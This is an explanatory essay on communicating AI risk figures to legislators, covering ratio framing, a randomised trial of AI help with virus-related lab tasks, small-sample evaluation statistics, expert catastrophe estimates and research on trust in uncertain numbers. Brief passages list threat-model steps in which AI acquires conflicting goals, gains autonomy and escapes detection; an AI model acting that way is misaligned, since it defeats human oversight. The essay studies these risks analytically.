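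Changing a single rate from "30%" to "3 in 10" does not help readers reason about it, because there is no other rate to combine it with. The change can still make the risk more vivid, as it did for Slovic's clinicians, and so may raise alarm.

### Ratios and differences

Describing a treatment's effect as a ratio rather than an absolute difference seems to make it look larger without making it easier to understand. Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2011 for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. They found that health professionals and members of the public understood relative and absolute reductions in risk about equally well. But people thought the relative reductions were larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found them more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations.

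Published AI figures tend to be ratios. The AI Security Institute writes in its summary that AI systems are "up to 90% better than human experts" at advising on problems in laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44%, so the best systems scored about 84%, a difference of 40 percentage points. Readers can easily mistake the "90%" for the systems' score.

The UK government's "40-fold improvement" in safeguards was an absolute gain of less than one working day of an expert's time. That may be enough to deter a casual user, but a state intelligence agency would hardly notice it.

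### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public randomised test of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, sat on the advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

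The main outcome was completing all three core tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group succeeded slightly less often than the group without AI, but this is weak evidence that AI made people worse, because the interval includes both a cut in success of three-quarters and an increase of more than two and a half times. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. In the "1 in X" form, 1 in 19 people succeeded with AI and 1 in 15 without, and a hurried reader could take 19 for the better score.

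The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, while experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. In both cases, the expected success rate was more than twice as high with AI. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore leaves open whether AI has an effect.

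After seeing how few people had finished, the team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial. The model combined evidence across tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

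The intervals for the three core tasks together and for a single typical task have the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence. The ratios for separate tasks don't simply multiply, because tasks differ in how much AI helps and the same able people tend to succeed at all of them. Multiplying three ratios of 1.42 gives about 2.9, but the model's estimate for the three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

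Other results favoured AI more clearly. The researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On the task in the table at the start of this section, AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Their higher success rate on that task fell just short of significance, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059. It became significant, at 0.025, when the researchers counted only people who attended at least 35 sessions. Of these, 51 of 64 AI users succeeded, against 40 of 64 in the other group. This comparison is weaker evidence, since the people who keep attending may differ between the groups.

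A careful briefing could say, "About one person in twenty completed the full sequence, with or without AI. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles the chance." It would also need to say that the models were from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models could help more, and users with more practice could benefit more, since participants had only four hours of training.

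### "Nearly five times"

The AI Security Institute's odds ratio of 4.7 is for non-experts writing protocols. The trial measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| | AISI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as success | a feasible written protocol | three completed laboratory tasks |
| Comparison group | internet alone | internet alone |
| Result | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
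| Type of ratio | odds | success rates |
| Success rate without AI | not given | 6.6% |

The type of ratio doesn't explain the gap. Converted to an odds ratio, the trial's 0.79 becomes 0.78, because odds and rates are nearly the same when few people succeed. The gap more likely exists because writing a plan and carrying it out are different skills. In the trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and AI users' belief that the models had helped them declined between the second week and the eighth.

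The appendix to AISI's report doesn't give the success rate either. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* still reported that AI makes success "almost five times more likely", which treats the odds as a rate.

It is possible to check how plausible that wording is. If the internet group's success rate is p, an odds ratio of 4.7 means that the AI group's success rate is higher by a factor of

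4.7 / (1 + 3.7p)

This factor reaches 4.5 only if p is below about 1.2%. If half the internet group succeeded, it is 1.6. If the interval of 2.8 to 7.9 is an ordinary 95% interval and each person wrote one protocol, an interval that narrow would have required roughly 1,500 people in each group at a baseline of 1.2%, but only about 150 at a baseline of 20%. The smaller study seems much more likely, so "almost five times more likely" is probably an exaggeration.

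Transformer also wrote that AISI "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab". AISI scored AI-generated protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacked an essential part, and then tested selected ones in a laboratory. The laboratory tests check the scoring, but they don't show that novices could carry out the protocols they had written.

AISI has also done laboratory studies with novices, but reports them without numbers. It writes that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model. The UK government went further in its press release, saying that AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". To support that claim, a study needs a group that fails without AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four people finished the core tasks with AI and five finished them without it, so AISI's sentence would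 be true of that trial but the government's would not.

AISI reports that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern on one task and found no reliable link. Even a strong link wouldn't prove that using the model caused the success, since keen participants may both use the model more and work harder.

### Three runs in ten

Small samples cause the same problem in tests of AI systems. Suppose an evaluator has two systems each attempt a simulated attack on a computer network ten times. The older system completes the attack in 3 runs and the newer one in 6. A headline could say the newer system is "twice as capable".

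The Wilson method gives a confidence interval for a rate that works reasonably well with few runs. For a success rate p in n runs, the limits of the 95% interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. With p = 0.6, it runs from about 31% to 83%. The older system's true rate could therefore be 50% and the newer one's 40%.

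Overlapping intervals don't by themselves prove that two rates could be equal, so testing the difference directly is better. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. If the systems were equally good, a gap of at least three runs would appear more than a third of the time. The ratio of the two success rates is 2, but its interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.9.

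The evaluator would need about 42 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 30% and 60%. Each run can take hours, which is one reason evaluators settle for ten.

AISI also normally runs each task ten times, but most of its published scores are averages over many tasks. It calculates the error from how much the success rate varies between tasks. These averages can be much more precise than a result from ten runs of a single scenario. Extra runs on one simulated network, however many, would not show how a system performs on a different network.

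From "3 of 10 runs", the reader can see how small the test was, whereas "30%" could also mean 300 of 1,000, for which the 95% confidence interval is only 27% to 33%. The writer should keep the actual number of runs, because changing "3 of 10" to "30 in 100" would suggest that the test had 100 runs.

"Twice as capable" would be a poor description of a rise from 30% to 60% in a system's success rate on one attack, even if the rates came from thousands of runs. The newer system succeeds twice as often on that attack, but it also fails 43% less often, and its odds of success are 3.5 times as high. An adviser could tell a legislator, "The newer system finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs and the older one in 3 of 10. That is too few runs to be sure that the newer system is better."

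## Comparing catastrophe estimates with known risks

An expert's probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgement rather than a count, unlike a success rate. Few people intuitively grasp a 10% chance of catastrophe, and speakers who quote one to legislators often compare it with a known risk, or reference risk, such as that of flying.

The best-known figures come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios also reported estimates of 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and as much as 20% from Elon Musk.

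### How researchers collect the probabilities

Researchers also collect estimates by surveying many experts at once. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts told them that many questions involved large uncertainties and asked for their "current best guesses".

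In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts. A third approach is to use a standing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in earlier prediction contests.

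These groups asked about very different events:

| Source | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | human extinction | ten years | over 10% |
| AI Impacts | extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | none | median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI's "dangerous capabilities" | September 2030 | mean 21.5% |
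| Forecasting Research Institute | over 10% of people die within five years because of AI, if AI progress is rapid | 2030, 2050, 2100 | median expert 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | median expert 62% |

The 5% and the 62% for 2050 come from the same panel in the same survey. A speaker could call either one "the chance of an AI catastrophe".

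Showing people known risks can also change the estimates they give. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group of respondents first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. In *FAQ*, a defence of the AI Impacts survey she leads, Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, and is unlikely to type 5. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting personally under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, because most had already formed views. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with AI researchers.

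### Counted frequencies and judged probabilities

Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators record nearly every fatal crash, so deaths per flight can be calculated from actual counts. Flying changes slowly enough that this past frequency also predicts the next year's fairly well.

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for a count of them to give a reliable rate. Engineers instead count how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and use a model of the plant to calculate how often those failures would combine to damage the reactor core. The estimate depends on the model, but other engineers can check the model's parts.

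Nobody has a comparable model for AI. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, a think-tank article responding to Hubinger, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation objects that neither a historical record nor an empirical model supports the 10%. He adds that extinction would require a long chain of events: AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome any remaining barriers.

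An analyst could estimate the probability of each of these five steps, given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiply the estimates. If every step had a 63% chance, the product would be about 10%. At 80% per step it would be about 33%, and at 40% about 1%. Each estimate would still be a judgement, and modest disagreements about the estimates would change the result greatly.

A probability based on judgment can still be informative. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred separate events and about ten of them happen, she has earned some trust. But her record will consist of events that resolved within a few years, and her accuracy on those may not carry over to extinction. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be compatible with an estimate of either 1% or 20%.

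### The plane comparison

The most widely repeated comparison, with a plane crash, comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology. They used it in their March 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, and it reached a larger audience that month through a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The essay asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it put the chance of a crash that kills everyone aboard at 10%.

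The essay attributes the figure to a 2022 survey of over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". This is the AI Impacts survey, but its respondents were conference authors, and many had no part in building the leading systems. According to the essay, half of the respondents gave a 10% or greater chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

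AI Impacts asked three questions that could lie behind this claim:

| Question | Median | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome (e.g. human extinction), if AI comes to outperform people at every task? | 5% | the general sample |
| Will AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 5% | a random subset |
| Will human inability to control AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 10% | another random subset |

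The essay used the higher of the two medians, which came from the control question, the one that best fits its wording. A median of 10% does mean that at least half of that subset gave 10% or more. However, losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the control question should have had the lower median. AI Impacts suggests that chance differences between the subsets may explain the reversal, or that a specific story made the outcome seem more likely.

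On the "extremely bad" question, 48% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 25% gave zero. Raskin seems to have been referring to this question on NBC, since a summary of the interview, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, says "nearly half" of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. When Lord Strasburger cited the 2022 survey in the House of Lords in 2026, he said "most" instead of "nearly half".

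Critics also question who answers these surveys. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that they attract junior people and those eager to be heard. Grace's best reply uses the larger 2023 survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median as everyone else, so worried specialists can't have produced that figure. She concedes that many respondents may have pictured outcomes other than extinction.

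Even if the survey were perfect, the analogy would leave out the time frame and the benefits of AI. A flight lasts hours, while the survey questions had no deadline. A traveller who stays at the gate loses a trip, but a society that refuses to build advanced AI also gives up its benefits. The same respondents gave an average probability of 24% to an "extremely good" outcome and 14% to an "extremely bad" one. The 14% somewhat strengthens the essay's case, since a passenger who weighed every engineer's opinion equally would use the average, which is above 10%.

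The more serious problem for a legislator is that the plane comparison doesn't distinguish large estimates from much smaller ones. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at about 1 in 30 million. A plane with a 10% chance of crashing would be three million times as dangerous, and one with a 0.1% chance would still be 30,000 times as dangerous. Hardly anyone would board either, so asking people whether they would board gets the same answer for estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and it can't help anyone choose between the experts who hold them.

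### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran their three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, over the five years to September 2030.

For every risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points experts gave to the catastrophic level. Assuming companies and governments add no further protections, that average exceeded 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective protections, it exceeded 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

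| Risk, without further protections | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

These intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how far the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on catastrophic outcomes. An average can also hide a split. If four-fifths of a panel said 2% and the rest said 50%, the mean would be 11.6%, a figure nobody on the panel gave.

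The choice of experts may have raised the averages. In the two recruitment channels where the team could track responses, 163 of 826 people (20%) took part. Others nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People also tend to specialise in what worries them. The paper acknowledges all this and notes that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

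The definition of "catastrophic" needs as much care as the percentages. Over a million deaths would qualify, as would losses of more than $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent or a "total surveillance state". The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. It also warns in a footnote that small changes to such definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

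According to another footnote, the 18 results should not be combined. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If all 18 described the same event, the chance would still be 10%. The team did not ask the experts for an overall probability, and according to the press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), the figures "should not be aggregated".

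In a University of Queensland release (2026), however, study co-author Michael Noetel gives a single figure, saying that experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes "from AI" within five years. This is defensible as a lower limit, because the chance of any catastrophe can't be smaller than the chance of a particular one. But a reader could easily mistake it for the panel's estimate of the total probability, and the panel made no such estimate.

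### What regulators tolerate

In the GlobeNewswire release, Neil Thompson, a co-author of the paper, compared the results with "nuclear power or aviation", where "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable". MIT Sloan published the same release under a heading that describes AI's catastrophic risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The paper makes a similar claim and cites American dam safety guidelines.

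A tolerability threshold is the highest risk that a regulator will normally accept. Comparing one with the Delphi result requires converting the five-year figure to a yearly one. A 10% chance over five years is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 1 in 48.

| What the figure covers | Size |
|---|---|
| Airliner design: a failure that would cause a fatal crash (US and European rules) | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
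| Nuclear power: damage to a reactor's core (US objective) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Major industrial site: an accident that kills 50 or more (UK guideline) | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| AI: one of the 18 risks causes a catastrophe (Delphi panel) | over 10% in five years, about 1 in 48 per year |

Thompson is right that no regulator would license a reactor with a 1-in-48 yearly chance of catastrophe. But nuclear safety limits apply to one reactor, one site or one design, while the Delphi estimates apply to AI worldwide. If 440 reactors all just met the American objective for core damage, the chance of at least one having core damage would be about 4% a year, or about 20% over five years.

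The study's definition of catastrophe is also wide enough to include two nuclear accidents, because both pass its $100 billion threshold. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, and Belarus put its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over thirty years. Two such accidents in roughly 70 years of nuclear power imply about a 13% chance of one in any five-year period, although with only two events the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 40%. By the study's definition, then, the nuclear industry's record may be no better than a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years. Some governments did find that risk intolerable and closed their reactors, while others kept theirs running.

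Aviation's worst accident, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. A million deaths would be about 1,700 times as many, and regulators generally require deadlier accidents to be less likely. Thompson's comparison therefore understates the gap for the part of the panel's 10% that involves mass death.

### Five airliners a day

Noetel had made a more exact comparison in January 2026, before the Delphi results came out. He was writing about a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. He compared the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day, "1 every 4 hours", although one every four hours would be six a day. He called this at least 4,000 times the risk of flying, which kills about 150 people a year.

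The figures imply about 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI, or 330 people on each of five planes a day. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number it would kill. Noetel cites estimates of catastrophe by 2100 that start at 2%, but doesn't give the death toll behind his multiple. The toll makes an enormous difference:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths a year, 2% chance over 74 years | Multiple of flying's 150 |
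|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 270 | 2 |
| 800 million | 216,000 | 1,400 |
| 8 billion | 2.2 million | 14,400 |

The Delphi study's threshold is one million deaths, while Karger and colleagues used 800 million in the forecasting tournament that supplied many of the best-known estimates. A legislator who hears "4,000 times" needs to know which death threshold the estimate uses before she can judge the claim.

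Comparing the risk to daily plane crashes also presents a possible loss as a certain one. Five crashes a day would kill people every day, and governments would ground the planes within a week. A 2% chance of catastrophe means that the catastrophe most likely won't happen, but that a vast number of people would die at once if it did. The two problems differ even if the average number of deaths is the same, because a government can learn from the first crash but might not get a second chance after a global catastrophe.

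### Micromorts, revolvers and yearly risks

The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced the micromort around 1980 as a common unit for risks of death. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A parachute jump carries about 10 micromorts, and Noetel puts a commercial flight at about 0.03.

Converting a catastrophe estimate into micromorts requires both its probability and the share of people it would kill. A 10% chance of extinction gives each person 100,000 micromorts. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills one million of the world's eight billion people gives each person 12.5, slightly more than one parachute jump. The Delphi study counts both events as catastrophic. A catastrophe that caused only financial losses would add no micromorts.

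Russian roulette is a cruder unit. One pull of the trigger, with one bullet in six chambers, carries a risk of about 17%. The philosopher Toby Ord used the comparison in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six. His estimate for AI alone was one in ten, which the six-chamber comparison overstates. It overstates the 5% median from AI Impacts more than threefold.

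Yearly figures are easier to compare with the risks that governments already manage. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2026 and 2100, a period of 74 years. If the risk r is the same every year, humanity avoids catastrophe with probability (1 − r)^74, which must equal 0.9. Then

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/74) = 0.00142

or about 1 in 700 a year. Simply dividing 10% by 74 gives 1 in 740, which is close because the total is small.

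A catastrophe estimate needs a deadline to be converted into a yearly risk. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over one decade, is about 1 in 95 a year. The AI Impacts question had no deadline, so its 5% has no yearly equivalent.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which few experts on AI believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for rapid AI progress reach the same 10% by 2100, and its figures for earlier dates show how the risk might be distributed:

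| Period | Constant yearly risk | Yearly risk implied by the median experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 400 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 485 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 925 |

On these figures, the constant rate understates the risk during the present decade, the period today's legislators can influence most, by more than 40%. The implied rates are approximate because each median may come from a different person. They also apply only if AI progresses rapidly. The median expert estimate for slow progress was 2% by 2100, or about 1 in 3,700 a year.

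### Research on risk comparisons

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers that ranked risk comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The top-ranked comparisons were between a risk and the same risk at another time, a standard, or a different estimate of that risk. They ranked comparisons with unrelated risks, such as smoking or driving, at the bottom because they thought people would resent them as attempts to belittle their worries.

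By this ranking, "would you board this plane?" belongs at the bottom. A comparison with the superforecasters' estimate would be near the top. The fact that the AI Impacts median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022 would also rank near the top, although neither would help a newcomer judge whether 5% is a lot.

The ranking was based on experience and earlier criticism rather than testing. In 1990 Emilie Roth and colleagues tested it by showing four varied groups 14 comparisons from the manual, all about a fictional factory that used the toxic gas ethylene oxide. The groups' ratings did not correlate with the predicted order.

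One possible explanation was that the participants had no conflict with the imaginary manager. Branden Johnson examined this in studies published in 2003 and 2004. In the second, 303 New Jersey residents rated ten comparisons, and some of the residents read that the town and the factory were in conflict. The average rating was positive for every comparison, and reading about the conflict made no significant difference. Ratings also did not fall when the manager added that the risk should therefore be acceptable. The residents ranked the comparisons very differently from one another.

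These experiments give little reason to ban comparisons with unrelated risks, but they don't show that such comparisons inform anyone. Participants mainly judged the statements, and the researchers did not test whether a comparison helped people tell a large risk from a small one. The manager was trying to reassure people about a small risk that scientists had calculated. Most people who compare the risk from AI with the risk of a plane crash want to raise alarm about a risk that experts have only guessed at, and legislators may react differently to that.

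### A common scale for regulators

These comparisons can help governments set priorities. A minister with one budget for dams, pandemics and AI needs to compare them on the same scale, which risk managers usually do by multiplying likelihood by harm. Grace argues that policy always involves a bet on the future, so a decision not to regulate AI also relies on a guess about the risk. A comparison at least makes that guess explicit, so people can ask why a government accepts a level of risk from AI developers that it would forbid at a chemical plant.

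However, a common scale can make guesses look like measurements. "1 in 700 a year" looks as reliable as a road-death statistic beside it, though that statistic comes from death certificates and the catastrophe estimate comes from a questionnaire. Castro's objection applies fully to such precision. It is weaker as an argument that the risk is low, because the absence of a historical record does not support 0.1% any more than 10%.

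Legislators who doubt the estimate can still use the comparison by asking how wrong the experts would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the Delphi panel overstated each risk a hundredfold, so that 10% in five years is really 0.1%. That is about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is the British limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people. A legislator could still find that risk too high if the catastrophe she has in mind would kill a million. The study doesn't show how much of the 10% involves deaths, because experts gave one probability for all kinds of harm combined.

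## Precision, uncertainty and trust

Suppose an evaluator tells a committee that an AI system fails at half of all five-hour tasks, but that the task length with that failure rate could be anywhere from two to twenty hours. A legislator might doubt the five-hour figure, respect the evaluator for admitting the range, and decide not to rely on the AI system. Trust in the number, trust in whoever reports it, and trust in the AI system are separate, and one message can raise one while lowering another. A claim that a briefing "increased trust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

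Experiments on presenting numbers usually measure only the first two, and usually test official statistics or health risks rather than AI figures. More trust is not always better, because an imprecise figure deserves less trust.

### Numbers instead of words

Experts sometimes leave numbers out because they expect the audience to struggle with them. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a review by the psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people often prefer to get numbers, and that numbers can raise comprehension and trust and reduce overestimates of risk. The review adds that the presenter has to make the numbers usable, for example by doing the arithmetic for the audience and showing whether a value is good or bad.

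*Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* describes two of the main studies, both from medicine. Gurmankin, Baron and Armstrong found that people trusted numeric statements of a risk more than verbal ones and felt more comfortable with them. Peters, Hart, Tusler and Fraenkel found that people who saw numbers about a drug's side effects understood the risk better than those who saw only words, and were more willing to take the drug. The advantage held even for people who were poor at maths.

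It's less clear why numbers raise trust. *Numeric social-media posts engage people with climate science* raises the possibility that readers treat a number as a sign of trustworthiness without thinking about its value. If so, readers would trust a wrong number as much as a right one. Written answers in an earlier drug study suggest that people can reflect on the statistics they see, but such answers don't measure how much people respond to a number's size.

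### Round and precise numbers

A presenter who gives a number must also choose how many digits to include. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave 1,047 American online workers three news extracts, each with two important numbers. Some workers saw precise numbers, such as 41,282 applicants, and others saw numbers rounded to one digit, such as 40,000. Everyone then tried to recall the six numbers and work out three new quantities from them, such as the percentage of applicants who got a place.

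The researchers marked an answer correct if it was within 10% of the *precise* value, even for people who had seen only the round one. The round numbers still won easily:

| Answers within 10% of the precise value | Saw precise numbers | Saw round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 49% | 68% |
| Estimates of new quantities | 27% | 60% |

The gap was larger for the new quantities because round numbers also made the calculation easier. People who had seen round numbers were 40 to 55 percentage points more likely to give an estimate that matched the numbers they recalled. They were also half as likely to be wrong by 100% or more, an error that usually came from adding a digit.

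Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the figures in their test so that rounding never changed one by more than 10%, so the test did not cover the much larger errors that rounding to one significant digit can cause. For example, a 16-hour time horizon would become 20 hours, which is 25% too long. Rounding to two digits keeps the error below 5%, and in a separate survey of 72 people, about 80% found two or three digits acceptable.

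Growth rates need more care, because small errors compound. A quantity that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 202 over three years. Rounding the doubling time to five months reduces that factor to about 147.

Precise numbers have their own advantage, because people take a precise estimate as a sign that the speaker is confident, as Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found in a 2014 paper in *Psychological Science*. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when surveyors measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet, they reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure trust in their own experiment, so it can't show whether the readers who remembered "40,000" better also believed it less.

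Most AI figures don't warrant the extra confidence that precision suggests. METR's "4 hours 49 minutes" for Claude Opus 4.5 sounds accurate to the minute, but its uncertainty interval runs from under two hours to over twenty. "About five hours" is easier to remember and implies less precision, though it still doesn't show how wide the interval is.

### Ranges and admissions of doubt

Many scientists and officials worry that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website.

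In the first experiment, people read an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the estimate. A second also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

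Combining the four online experiments gave these effects, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing about uncertainty:

| Outcome | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | about 0 | −0.21 |

Giving a range reduces readers' trust in a number only a little. Saying vaguely that the number could be "higher or lower" reduces it much more, probably because the phrase sets no limit on the error and readers can imagine a large one. But when the researchers added only "estimated" or "around", readers thought the number was no less certain than before.

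The ranges in the first experiment were narrow, but the third used a range even wider than METR's for Opus 4.5. The figure was a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when people saw the estimate and both ends of the range. It did fall when they saw the range without the estimate, or the estimate with "±99,000". In a later experiment on migration figures, the plus-or-minus form did not significantly reduce trust, so the evidence against it is mixed.

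The migration experiment is relevant to AI because migration is a divisive subject. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the numbers less, but seeing a range affected them no differently from anyone else.

Less encouragingly, when van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range in their second experiment, readers found the number about equally uncertain each time. They noticed the range but made little use of its width. A legislator who sees "two to twenty hours" may similarly conclude only that the figure is uncertain. An adviser can help by explaining what the width means for the legislator's decision, for instance that the system could be a year ahead of the trend or a year behind it.

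The BBC experiment showed that the results hold outside a survey. Readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered questions, those who saw the range found the rate more uncertain than the others did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test early in the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries, and reported the results in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. The figure they tested was that 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 need hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. Giving the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence significantly reduced trust in the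 source.

Many AI figures are forecasts, and people could react differently to uncertainty about the future than to uncertainty about the past. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK either the past week's average daily deaths or a forecast for the next week, which was 591 with a range of 371 to 1,081. Including a range did not significantly affect trust in either kind of figure.

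In one study cited by Kerr and colleagues, however, people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists. An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a re-analysis of earlier work by Branden Johnson found that 25% to 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Because a committee has few members, even one who reacts badly can matter.

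### What people think "likely" means

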